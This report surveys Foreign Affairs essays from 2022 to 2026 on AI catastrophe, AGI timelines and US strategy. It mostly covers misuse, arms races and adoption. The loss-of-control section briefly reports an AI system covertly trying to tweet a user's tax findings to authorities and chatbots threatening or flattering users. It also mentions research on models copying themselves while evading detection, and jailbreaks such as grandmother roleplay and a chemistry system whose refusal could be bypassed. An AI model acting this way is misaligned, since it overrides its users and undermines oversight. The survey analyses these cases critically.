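# Foreign Affairs essays on AI existential risk, superintelligence and AGI timelines

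## What has Foreign Affairs published on catastrophic AI risk since ChatGPT?

*Foreign Affairs* is an American magazine about international relations, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a nonpartisan, nonprofit membership organization. It says it has been the leading forum for serious discussion of American foreign policy since its founding in 1922 (Foreign Affairs, 2025). After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the magazine's contributors began to argue about whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Some warn that it could, others think the United States is making a mistake by chasing human-level AI, and several ask whether rival powers could ever agree to hold the technology back.

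These essays are interesting largely because of who reads Foreign Affairs. An argument about AI published there can reach people who write export controls or negotiate treaties, and who may never read a machine learning paper. Time's *High, Grey Brow*, a profile of Foreign Affairs for its 25th anniversary, described it as a place where chancellors, premiers and secretaries of state debated the issues of their day. The American Spectator's *The Best of 100 Years of Foreign Affairs* calls it the most influential foreign policy journal in the country. Its first issue included an article by John Foster Dulles, who later became secretary of state.

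The positions on AI risk in *Foreign Affairs* belong to the named authors, not to the magazine. In the first issue, the founding editor, the Harvard historian Archibald Cary Coolidge, disclaimed responsibility for the opinions in any article and accepted it only "for giving them a chance to appear there," a statement that Foreign Affairs (2026) still prints. In the longer version that ADESP's *Foreing Affairs* reproduces, Coolidge expected some writers to "flatly disagree with others" and ruled out only "mere vagaries." Publication therefore means that the editors found a view competent and serious enough to print, but whether the view is right depends on the author's arguments.

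The magazine prints six issues a year, and its website carries the print essays along with others that appear only online. Print essays can go online before their issue date. Maria Fantappie and Vali Nasr's essay in the January/February 2024 issue, for example, went online on November 20, 2023 (Foreign Affairs, 2024). Online essays carry a single date and can respond to events faster. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026), for instance, is dated February 10, 2026, and is not listed in the contents of that spring's printed issues. Most of the argument about AI catastrophe in Foreign Affairs has appeared only online.

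### Terms, and three separate questions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at most or all cognitive tasks. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complains that definitions are "all over the map": some people mean human-level intelligence, some mean only the kinds of thinking that matter to the economy, and some mean a new form of transhuman life. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will be built, so two authors who define AGI differently can give dates ten years apart while expecting much the same machines.

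A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as an engineered pandemic, whether or not it would end humanity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects; the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term. AI could cause either kind of disaster through misuse, if people deliberately use it to do harm, such as by making a weapon. It could also do so through loss of control, if people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their intentions.

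Policy essays also use a few technical terms. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and compute is the chips and processing power needed to train and run them. Adoption is the spread of existing AI through an economy, government or army, as distinct from building stronger models. Here, a "risk-focused" writer is one who treats AI catastrophe or superintelligence as a serious near-term policy concern, and a "deflationary" writer is one who considers AGI distant, ill-defined or a poor basis for policy.

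The essays address three questions, often together: whether AI could cause a catastrophe, when AGI will come, and what states should do. An answer to one doesn't settle the others. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, clearly combines the first two. It says MIRI's staff would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and it forecasts an unprecedented catastrophe if such AI arrives this decade. That forecast needs a separate argument for why people would fail to control such AI, because fast progress alone doesn't show that they would. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which MIRI quotes, doesn't commit its signers to any date.

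A single person may not fit one label either. Sebastian Mallaby, a writer at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), published a long history of AI in 2026. According to RealClearBooks' *The Oppenheimer of AI* (2026), Mallaby concludes that competition has sidelined the people who warned of extinction. In *The AI Trilemma*, a conversation with Kurtz-Phelan posted by CFR, the magazine's publisher, he also stands by a *Foreign Affairs* piece he wrote with Sebastian Elbaum. The piece doubts whether superintelligence is the right goal, and Mallaby calls the belief that it is "the singularity delusion." These views are consistent, since someone can regret that competition has crowded out caution and also think the competitors have chosen the wrong goal.

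### Before ChatGPT: MacAskill's essay

Foreign Affairs had presented AI as a threat to human survival about three months before ChatGPT came out. Its centennial issue, for September/October 2022, opened with *The beginning of history* by William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher whose book *What We Owe the Future* appeared the same year. MacAskill (2022) begins by noting that about ten people have lived and died for every person alive today. If humanity lasts a million years, as the average mammal species does, a thousand people will live in the future for every person alive now. The loss from extinction would therefore be far greater than the lives of one generation.

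In the opening of his Foreign Affairs essay, which RealClearHistory carried as *Is Humanity Just Beginning?* (2022), MacAskill calls humanity's ability to end itself the most profound development since the magazine's first issue. He lists "uncontrolled artificial intelligence" alongside climate change, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He then discusses practical obstacles, including thin funding for work that reduces these risks and the difficulty of getting governments to cooperate.

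The sum measures how much is at stake, not how likely the disaster is, and it would be the same if the danger were an asteroid. It also depends on caring a great deal about people who do not yet exist, which is the central commitment of longtermism, the school of thought MacAskill defends. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, says longtermists hope that humans or their digital descendants will survive for millions, billions or even trillions of years. A defense official who finds that too remote to plan for could still worry about AI, because an engineered pandemic in the next decade would kill people who are alive now.

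### How much of the print magazine concerns AI?

Judging by titles, Foreign Affairs has published little on catastrophic AI risk since ChatGPT's release. The count below covers 20 of the 24 issues dated 2023 to 2026, mostly from lists in the library catalogue of Sciences Po Lyon. The missing issues are March/April 2023, September/October 2023, January/February 2024 and November/December 2026.

An essay counts as an AI essay if its title or subtitle names AI. Book reviews, letters and replies do not count.

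| Year | Issues counted | Essays listed | AI in the title | Of these, on catastrophe or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 44 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 5 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6 | 68 | 1 | 0 |
| 2026 | 5 | 55 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 224 | 5 | 1 |

Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall's "AI and the New Age of Bioweapons" (September/October 2026) is the only essay on catastrophe among the roughly 45 on AI that Foreign Affairs has published since ChatGPT's release. The same issue has a review essay by Mallaby, subtitled "AI and the Future of Humanity," which would bring the count to two if reviews were included.

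These figures are best read as minimums. A count by title misses essays that discuss AI under another name, and six more look like candidates: four on the future of war or military technology, Jake Sullivan's "The Tech High Ground," and "The New Bioweapons" by Roger Brent, Greg McKelvey and Jason Matheny. Adding all six would bring the total to eleven, still only about one essay in 20, and just one of the six appears to be mainly about a catastrophic risk. The missing issues matter more, because September/October 2023 contained "The AI Power Paradox," one of the magazine's best-known essays on governing AI, by the political analyst Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. The catalogue's lists for September/October 2025 and September/October 2026 also each leave roughly 25 pages unaccounted for, enough for one or two essays.

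### The essays

In August 2023, Foreign Affairs published "How to Prevent an AI Catastrophe" online, by Markus Anderljung and Paul Scharre, who both work on AI policy at research institutes. Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison followed in October with "The Path to AI Arms Control." The clearest example of the more skeptical side is "The Cost of the AGI Delusion," which Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, wrote with Lauren Kahn in 2025. Horowitz also wrote "What America Gets Wrong About the AI Race" with Radha Iyengar Plumb, an essay the Council on Foreign Relations lists among its experts' work.

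Other online essays discuss AI without making catastrophe their main subject. *Artificial Intelligence's Threat to Democracy* (Easterly, Schwab and Conley, 2024) is about elections. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is about strategy under uncertainty, including uncertainty about whether superintelligence will arrive suddenly.

The table gathers these with the print essays. It is a selection of relevant work, and the website has carried more.

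| Date | Essay | Authors and their work at the time | Kind of author | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept/Oct 2022 | *The Beginning of History* | William MacAskill, University of Oxford | Scholar | Could there be a catastrophe? |
| Aug 2023, online | *How to Prevent an AI Catastrophe* | Markus Anderljung, Centre for the Governance of AI; Paul Scharre, Center for a New American Security | Policy researchers | Catastrophe; what states should do |
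| Sept/Oct 2023 | *The AI Power Paradox* | Ian Bremmer, Eurasia Group; Mustafa Suleyman, head of Inflection AI | Political analyst; laboratory figure | What states should do |
| Oct 2023, online | *The Path to AI Arms Control* | Henry Kissinger, former secretary of state; Graham Allison, Harvard | Former official; scholar | What states should do |
| Nov/Dec 2023 | *AI Is Already at War* | Michèle Flournoy, WestExec Advisors | Former official | Military adoption |
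| Nov/Dec 2023 | *The Coming AI Economic Revolution* | James Manyika, Google; Michael Spence, economist | Technology executive with a research background; scholar | Economic growth |
| Jan 2024, online | *Artificial Intelligence’s Threat to Democracy* | Jen Easterly and Cait Conley, US cybersecurity agency; Scott Schwab, Kansas secretary of state | Serving officials | Misuse in elections |
| 2025, online | *What America Gets Wrong About the AI Race* | Michael Horowitz, University of Pennsylvania; Radha Iyengar Plumb, lately of the Pentagon | Scholar and former official; former official | What states should do |
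| Sept 2025, online | *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* | Michael Horowitz; Lauren Kahn, Georgetown University | Scholar and former official; policy researcher | When AGI will come; what states should do |
| Nov/Dec 2025 | *The AI Grand Bargain* | Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins, lately of the White House | Former officials | What states should do |
| Jan 2026, online | *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* | – | – | When AGI will come; what states should do |
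| Feb 2026, online | *The AI Divide* | Sam Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment; Anton Leicht | Policy researchers | Countries outside the US-Chinese contest |
| By 2026 | Piece on the "singularity delusion" | Sebastian Mallaby and Sebastian Elbaum, CFR | Writer; computer scientist | Is AGI the right goal? |
| July/Aug 2026 | *How to Survive the AI Shock* | James Davidson; Matthew Slaughter, Dartmouth | Slaughter: scholar | Economic and political disruption |
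| Sept/Oct 2026 | *AI and the New Age of Bioweapons* | Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, former White House homeland security adviser | Former official | Catastrophe through misuse |
| Sept/Oct 2026, review | *God From the Machine* | Sebastian Mallaby, CFR | Writer | AI and humanity's future |

Former officials and policy scholars wrote most of these essays. Suleyman ran a company that trained large models and Manyika was a senior figure at another, but nobody in the table had the job of testing whether frontier models follow their developers' instructions. This shapes the debate, because these writers know how export controls and arms talks work but mostly have to rely on others for the technical question of whether people could lose control of an AI system.

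The subjects of the essays shift a little from year to year, though any trend drawn from so few essays is weak. Catastrophe and arms control stand out in 2023, alongside war and the economy. The 2025 essays focus mostly on how the United States should compete, and include open doubts about AGI as a goal. The 2026 essays cover a wider range of subjects, including poorer countries, economic disruption and biological weapons. Among the five AI essays in the counted print issues, the only catastrophic danger named in a title is people using AI to make pathogens, in an essay from the fourth year after ChatGPT. None of the five titles mentions loss of control. Because the online essays are a selection, they can't show whether the magazine now publishes more on AI than it did.

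## How could AI cause a catastrophe, according to the essays?

In most of the *Foreign Affairs* essays that warn of catastrophe, people cause it. A terrorist uses a model to help make a pathogen, or two governments rush unsafe systems into service because each fears falling behind. The essays give much less space to AI that acts against its makers' wishes. The difference matters for policy because keeping dangerous models away from terrorists does little to protect against a model that its own developer can't control.

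### Misuse and the chemists' experiment

*How to Prevent an AI Catastrophe* (Anderljung and Scharre, 2023) opens with an experiment from April 2023. Academics at Carnegie Mellon University connected an AI system to a hypothetical laboratory and asked it to produce various substances. Given only the words "synthesize ibuprofen," it worked out the steps that laboratory machines would need to follow. It also wrote instructions for a World War I chemical weapon and a date-rape drug. It nearly did the same for sarin, a nerve gas, and stopped only after a web search turned up the gas's history. This did not reassure the chemists much, because a user could get around the search by changing the terminology.

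The system could plan a synthesis from a plain request, and its refusals were easy to get around, but this is far from showing that an amateur could make a weapon. The laboratory was hypothetical and the poisons were already known. Anyone wanting to use them would still have to buy the ingredients, make a useful quantity without poisoning themselves, and find a way to spread it. Anderljung and Scharre say the chemists concluded that AI "can make devastating weapons," which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

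They also cite a second result, from March 2022, in which an AI system that chemists were testing listed 40,000 poisonous compounds within six hours. Many were new, and the system predicted that some would be deadlier than any known chemical weapon. However, predicting that a molecule is poisonous is far from producing a stockpile of it.

Neither experiment involved a pathogen, which matters because an infection can spread around the world, while a chemical attack mostly harms people near the release. For pathogens, Anderljung and Scharre rely on reasoning instead. They say only trained professionals can make biological weapons now, but AI could replace that expertise, so a future terrorist might need only an internet connection. The argument assumes that some people who want to kill on a huge scale are held back mainly by not knowing how, which seems plausible. But knowing the steps of a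 laboratory procedure is different from being able to carry them out, and Anderljung and Scharre cite no test of whether AI can give a novice that ability.

### Why dangerous models would spread, and what rules could do about it

Even if the developer of a model with these abilities guards it well, Anderljung and Scharre expect the abilities to spread. Someone could steal or leak the model, even one that regulators had barred from release. America's competitors are working on their own chip-making equipment. Computing hardware gets cheaper every year, and engineers keep finding ways to train models with less of it, so many more people will eventually be able to afford abilities that only a rich company can afford today.

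*The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023), published the same month, supports this with two examples. Meta's language model Llama-1 leaked onto the internet within days of its debut, and open-source teams needed only three years to match OpenAI's GPT-3 with models less than one-sixtieth of its size. This is decent evidence that abilities spread, but by the time they do, the leading developers have stronger models. Whether that protects anyone depends on the danger. A better model can find and fix the software flaw that an older model exploits, but a city can't be protected from a new virus that quickly.

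Since they think the spread is inevitable, Anderljung and Scharre want rules that buy time. The first set concerns chips. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands were the only providers of the hardware needed to make the most advanced ones, and they had already restricted sales to China. Anderljung and Scharre would add a registry of who owns advanced chips, to catch any that end up with prohibited buyers. They would also clarify when a developer is liable for harm that a model causes, and require a license for frontier models, which would work roughly as follows:

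1. Before training a model, the developer assesses the risks and reports them to a new agency, perhaps inside the Department of Commerce or the Department of Energy. The agency can demand changes, such as better protection against theft.
2. After training, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and for whether people can control it.
3. The agency conducts its own examination, with outside teams looking for flaws.
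4. The agency decides whether the developer can release the model widely, release it with safeguards, or not release it at all. It can pull a model from the market later if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

Governments would use the time to prepare. They would bar companies that make DNA to order from sending dangerous sequences to unauthorized customers, and might monitor sewage and airports for new pathogens. Some defenses would use AI, for example to recognize a pathogen that doesn't exist yet.

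The plan's weakness is that nobody knows how much time it would allow for building defenses. Anderljung and Scharre don't estimate that, or how long the work would take. If a model cheap enough to train without an industrial-scale supercomputer had a dangerous ability, the license would not apply to it.

The third step, a government examination, looks more valuable now than it did in 2023. According to Bilge and Miotti (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. That is the most dangerous rating in the company's own safety framework. Bilge and Miotti, who write for the campaign group ControlAI, also cite a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assesses whether its models reach such thresholds. Being unable to rule out a capability is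 weaker evidence than finding it. Even so, a company can reorganize its own safety team whenever it likes, but not a government agency.

### Biological weapons in 2026

Three years after Anderljung and Scharre warned about pathogens, the magazine published a print essay on the subject, Sherwood-Randall's *AI and the New Age of Bioweapons* (2026). The essay is about preparing for what its subtitle calls "a world of synthetic pathogens." In August 2026 she also led a Harvard report on the danger, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). She explained the report's reasoning in an interview with the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*.

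Sherwood-Randall told Goldsmith that work on biological weapons used to take a doctorate and a secret government laboratory, but that someone can now do it with "a laptop and an AI account." She says this is because language models supply more and more of the knowledge, AI can help design pathogens that have never existed in nature, and access to both is spreading. She also worries about cloud laboratories, which make things to order for remote customers. If an AI agent can order a virus and no person checks the order, nothing would stop the laboratory from making it. This partly answers the objection that attackers lack practical skill, since someone with no laboratory experience could pay for somebody else's.

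In one of her scenarios, terrorists use an open-source model to engineer a pathogen that resists known treatments and release it in American cities. In another, an enemy state secretly inoculates its own population, then spreads an illness in the United States just before a military campaign. When Goldsmith asked how much more power these models give a lone attacker, she said she couldn't quantify it, though that is the number a policymaker would most want to know.

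Sherwood-Randall's remedy, "deterrence by resilience," has two parts because there are different kinds of attackers. The United States could deter a foreign government by threatening retaliation, provided it can trace an attack quickly. Lone attackers are harder to deter, so the country also needs to be able to limit the damage by detecting an outbreak early and producing treatments fast, which would also make an attack less attractive. Current warning systems check for a list of known pathogens and would miss a synthetic one. She is more worried than Anderljung and Scharre about holding industry back, because the companies creating the risk would also have to supply the cures.

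Events in 2026 have strengthened parts of the misuse argument. In 2023, Anderljung and Scharre wrote only that future AI systems "might be able to create pathogens." Sherwood-Randall told Goldsmith that in August 2026, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute announced 16 viable, previously unknown viruses. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) says that the researchers used AI to create them, and that the news raised fears of similar attempts with more complex organisms. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports evidence that people are trying to misuse chatbots too. Anthropic then disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins.

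Neither finding shows whether an untrained person could do it. Experts at a leading university made the viruses, and a request to a chatbot doesn't show that the user had a laboratory or could have used the answer. A former senior health official told Axios that AI gives people "with some limited experience" a better chance of success in experiments, a more modest claim than Sherwood-Randall's claim about a laptop. Scientists disagree about how worried to be. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) calls for layered defenses before anyone proves that such weapons work. *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, notes that quite a few scientists consider current safeguards sufficient.

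### Companies with powers that states lack

Bremmer and Suleyman share the worry about misuse, but their main concern is who could stop it. They think AI combines features that earlier technologies did not. It improves very quickly, with the compute used to train the most powerful models having grown about tenfold a year for a decade. People can copy it as easily as any other software. Almost all of it has military as well as civilian uses, so a system built to diagnose diseases might also help someone create one. Nuclear weapons, by comparison, are dangerous but hard to make and hide, while cars are widespread but each accident does limited damage. The "paradox" of the title is that AI's rapid evolution creates problems for governments and also makes those problems steadily harder to solve.

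Bremmer and Suleyman also argue that governments are badly placed to respond. Outside China, a handful of companies decide what the leading models can do, who can use them and for what. The companies guard their algorithms and computing power, so officials have to regulate something they can't inspect. Bremmer and Suleyman call this a "technopolar" order, in which technology companies hold the kind of power within their own domains that once belonged to states. They point out that the European Union took a decade or more to regulate internet platforms, and that AI is developing faster.

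This part of the argument is overstated. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves note that Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and they judge that the United States had so far done far better than China at cutting off its rival's supplies. A government that can bar its most valuable companies from selling to certain customers still has a good deal of power over them. It may lack the knowledge to use that power well, and Bremmer and Suleyman are more convincing on that point.

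Their answer is "technoprudentialism." The word borrows from macroprudential policy, in which financial authorities watch for dangers to the whole financial system while trying not to choke off growth. A technoprudential authority would do the same for threats from AI to global stability. Bremmer and Suleyman set out five principles for it:

| Principle | What it would mean in practice |
|---|---|
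| Precautionary | Prevent irreversible harms before they happen; developers share the burden of proving that a system is safe |
| Agile | Update the rules as the technology changes |
| Inclusive | Bring companies into summits and agreements as signatories, with states keeping the final veto |
| Impermeable | Cover every country and the whole supply chain, from chips to users |
| Targeted | Match the tool to the risk, from voluntary guidance to strict enforcement |

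Bremmer and Suleyman propose at least three institutions. A scientific body would assess AI and its risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. Through a second, the United States and China would try to stop dangerous systems from spreading, using arms control methods to monitor chips and data centers. A "Geotechnology Stability Board," modeled on the Financial Stability Board, would respond to crises and could take down an extremely dangerous open-source model or direct national authorities to do so.

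The principle that rules should be impermeable is the least convincing. Bremmer and Suleyman want rules without loopholes because one "breakout" model could do enormous damage. But if models are as easy to copy as they say, every set of rules will have gaps, and a scheme that works only when every country and company complies will fail. Anderljung and Scharre's proposal is sturdier because it plans for that failure. The principle of inclusion also raises a conflict of interest, since Suleyman ran Inflection AI, one of the companies that might have gained a role in making the rules. The essay discloses this and warns against letting companies bend the rules in their own favor, but it doesn't explain how governments that "neither understand nor control AI" would notice if they did.

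By September 2026 Bremmer was putting more weight on human choices. *The AI risks being ignored* (Bremmer, 2026) suggests that the risks dominating the headlines may not be the ones worth worrying about. A column published two days later, *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* (2026), discusses the recent wave of doomsday talk, and its full title adds that the answer depends on whom you ask, and when. At a panel during the United Nations General Assembly that month, Bremmer discussed how the US-Chinese race was changing geopolitics. *The real risk of AI is how humans use it* (2026), from GZERO Media, the outlet Bremmer founded, summarizes the theme: the biggest risks may come from how people choose to use AI rather than from the technology itself. This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal, since most of the harms in the 2023 essay, from disinformation to surveillance, already involved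 people using AI. But that essay also argued that AI's own nature made it ungovernable by ordinary means, which fits poorly with the newer theme.

### A race between frightened governments

Henry Kissinger, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, describe the rivalry as a security dilemma in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published a year after Kissinger's death. In such a dilemma, each state's attempt to protect itself makes the others feel less safe, so all of them end up in more danger.

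Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie think that a leader who gets hold of superintelligent AI might first want to make sure nobody else does, and would expect any rival to want the same. Each side would then have a reason to sabotage the other. A superintelligent system could do this without open war, for example with a computer virus like Stuxnet, which is thought to have ruined a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges, or with disinformation that turns people in the other country against their own AI program.

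Neither side can tell who is ahead. Countries may stop publishing research, or even publish false results. American and British physicists stopped publishing during the Second World War, and the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the silence in 1942 and correctly guessed that the Americans were building a bomb. A sudden breakthrough could also put the trailing side ahead. Leaders who have to assume the worst would put "speed and secrecy over safety" and might deploy systems before they were ready.

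This argument works even if superintelligence is decades away, because leaders only need to believe that a rival might build it first. However, its evidence is history and analogy. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie report no case in which a government cut back on testing because of a rival, and say little about why leaders couldn't reassure each other, as nuclear powers sometimes have.

They also worry about wars fought by AI. Human armies stop when the pain becomes intolerable, and people have sometimes avoided fighting because they knew their own weaknesses. A machine feels no pain, and a chess program written without a rule for how the game ends could play on to its last pawn. That example describes a programmer's mistake, and a commander could give a military system conditions for stopping. It is harder to write conditions that still make sense in a war nobody foresaw, and to make sure the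 system follows them.

Kissinger and colleagues are less definite than Bremmer and Suleyman about how AI will affect the power of states. They suggest that companies might take over functions of government, open-source AI might let small groups defend and provide for themselves, or nation-states might become stronger. They also hope that AI could settle conflicts in ways people have missed. They don't indicate how likely any of this is, so the essay is more useful as a list of possibilities than as a forecast.

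### Loss of control itself

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe by escaping human control has more steps than the argument that people could misuse it. A model would have to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, be capable enough to do serious harm in the process, and keep people from noticing or stopping it in time. None of the 2023 and 2024 essays makes that argument about loss of control in full.

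Anderljung and Scharre write that nobody has worked out how to control AI behavior reliably. In one of their examples, a system whose task was to identify tax fraud tried to tweet its findings to the tax authorities without its user's knowledge. In another, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told one person that it had information that could make them "suffer and cry and beg and die." Nobody asked for either behavior, but neither system was in a position to resist correction. Two other examples are about misuse. A user got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by having it play the user's grandmother, and an anonymous tester told a bot called "ChaosGPT" to destroy humanity. The bot got stuck reading about the largest nuclear weapon ever built, then tweeted its plans.

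The more worrying evidence concerns abilities that could later help a model escape control. Meta's Cicero system played Diplomacy, a game of negotiation, at a human level. Some experiments found that language models told users what they wanted to hear, and more capable models seemed to do this more. Researchers had also begun to test whether models could make money online, acquire computing resources or copy themselves while avoiding detection. Anderljung and Scharre say it "remains unclear" whether a model would actively try to deceive or control its operators, but that the possibility alone is reason for concern.

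The other authors say less about how a catastrophe could happen. Bremmer and Suleyman define AGI as AI that exceeds human performance at any given task, a higher bar than many writers set. They call the danger that it could improve and copy itself beyond human control "admittedly speculative," and use that danger mainly to argue that Washington and Beijing should cooperate if such systems ever arrive. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie imagine AI becoming a practically independent political and military force against which people "could struggle to survive," but they don't explain how it would become independent. *The Path to AI Arms Control*, an earlier essay by Kissinger and Allison, raises the threat from superhuman machines as one of several questions. Sherwood-Randall's scenarios in the Goldsmith interview all involve human attackers.

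Some of the proposed defenses would work against both terrorists and runaway AI. A DNA company that screens every order for dangerous sequences could catch an order from either one. Licensing could also cover both dangers, since Anderljung and Scharre want developers to test both what a model can do and whether people can control it. The chip registry would help less against runaway AI, because it is meant to keep chips away from prohibited buyers, and a company that lost control of its own model would probably have bought its chips legally.

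## How soon is AGI, and should strategy depend on it?

A government that expects AGI in two years should spend differently from one that expects it in thirty. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn think Washington has begun, without good reason, to plan for the shorter timeline. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, from September 2025, they say AGI is probably not close and advise the United States to focus on using the AI it already has. The advice could be good even if the forecast is wrong, so it's worth testing them separately.

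### The case against chasing AGI

Horowitz and Kahn start with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who posted a picture of the Death Star the day before GPT-5's release in August 2025. He had already told Donald Trump that AGI would arrive during Trump's second term. Politicians took such forecasts seriously, with Senator Richard Blumenthal telling a hearing in 2024 that the latest prediction for AGI was one to three years, and a congressional commission calling for an effort to build it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The argument for such an effort is that an AGI could improve itself, quickly surpass people, and give its owner a lead that nobody else could close.

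Horowitz and Kahn reply that researchers can't agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows what would count as reaching it. They also thought GPT-5 looked like a normal advance. The best language models, they wrote, still had many of the same problems as in 2022: they reasoned shallowly, generalized badly, lacked long-term memory and made things up. Even some enthusiasts had cooled, including Altman, who now called AGI "not a useful concept." Finally, they appeal to history. Benjamin Franklin showed that lightning was electricity in 1752, but Nikola Tesla developed alternating current only in the late 1880s, and most homes waited years more for power outlets. A German invented the modern combustion engine, yet Ford came to dominate the car market through better production.

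Some of these arguments are weak. A state can prepare for a machine that does most of a scientist's work without deciding whether to call it AGI. If Altman's boasts in July were unreliable, his statements in August were no more reliable. The history shows that inventions spread slowly, but the case for racing to AGI depends on AI doing something like helping to design its successors, and electricity never helped design better generators.

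The reading of GPT-5 was more reasonable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon," which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought it plausible that models would reach eight hours by that August, but they hadn't, and Greenblatt saw no very large jumps. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had expected superintelligence soon, also found slower progress than they had forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put measured progress in 2025 at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

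But Greenblatt also noted that the time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Horowitz and Kahn judged GPT-5 without considering that it could be an ordinary step in an accelerating trend.

Horowitz and Kahn also complain that the United States neglects AI adoption. China wants AI to be in widespread use across its industries by 2027 and part of the country's infrastructure by 2030. Washington, they say, is behind on the hardware, computing power and data systems that its own agencies need. They cite surveys in which 88 percent of companies' pilot projects never reach production, and a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that companies will scrap 40 percent of their AI agent deployments by 2027. These figures show that adoption is hard, but not that America is worse at it than China, because Horowitz and Kahn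 give no comparable figures for China.

Horowitz and Kahn want the government to train public employees to use AI, including when not to trust it, and to take up the nearly free access that OpenAI and Anthropic were offering agencies. They also want it to spend billions of dollars over a few years on better systems, above all at the Pentagon, partly because its example would encourage private firms. University researchers would get more computing resources. Horowitz and Kahn still want officials to think about AGI, and they accept that spending on chips and electricity would bring it closer, but they insist that pursuing it shouldn't hold back near-term adoption.

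### Kahl and Mallaby on winning the race

Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, also rejects the idea that the AI race has a finish line, but his argument depends less on AGI being far away. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he writes that the United States and China are competing in several areas at once, including the best models, the chips and data centers behind them, the standards other countries use, and AI in robots and weapons. A lead in one area doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others. American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 percent, yet the best Chinese models are already almost as good as American ones at drafting text or answering customers. Kahl therefore expects an "asymmetric" split, with America ahead in advanced services and China ahead in cheap models and smart machines.

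That picture is plausible if AI remains a collection of useful products, but less so if AI can do research. A country with seven times its rival's compute could then run many more artificial researchers and set some of them to work on robots and factories, so a lead in one area could produce leads in others.

Sebastian Mallaby discusses this possibility in his interview with Kurtz-Phelan, recorded in June 2026. He gives a fair account of the case for getting to AGI first: once a model can write all the code for its successor, and the successor can do the same, progress becomes so fast that nobody else can catch up. He says Anthropic holds this view especially strongly. His objection, the "singularity delusion" of his essay with Sebastian Elbaum, is about what happens after the model exists. A company that wants to use it must decide who is liable for mistakes and whether customers have agreed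 to share their data. Somebody also has to build the data centers and the power supply. Mallaby doesn't believe that a sufficiently clever model will find its own way around these obstacles.

Mallaby expects slow adoption even though he told the newsletter Faster, Please! that the frontier is accelerating "really, really fast." A surprising new model wouldn't refute this position, which makes it stronger than Horowitz and Kahn's. But the frictions he lists are those of banks and armies. AI laboratories, where AI would first speed up AI research, have few of them, and a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen would also face few. Slow adoption could therefore delay AI's economic benefits by years but barely delay some of its dangers.

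Mallaby's other idea takes its name from *The AI Trilemma*, the essay he published with Elbaum in February 2026. American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and he argues that these goals conflict. For example, the country needs data centers to compete, but voters hate them. Jobs are another example. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could disrupt half of entry-level jobs within five years, while two economists on a panel that Mallaby chaired expected unemployment of about 4.5 percent in three years.

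Mallaby thinks politicians should act whichever forecast is right, because Chinese imports eliminated only about two million American jobs over twelve years and still turned the country's politics against trade. He would give young Americans accounts holding shares in AI companies, replace part of the lost wages of people whom AI forces into lower-paid jobs, and shift taxes from labor to capital.

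"Trilemma" slightly overstates the conflict, since in a strict trilemma nobody can have all three things, and Mallaby seems to think a sensible government could have a decent amount of each. He says there is "no downside" to helping workers more, but the tax change on his own list has one. It is meant to make companies replace workers with machines a little more slowly, yet he also says the race with China may depend on which country puts AI to work across its economy.

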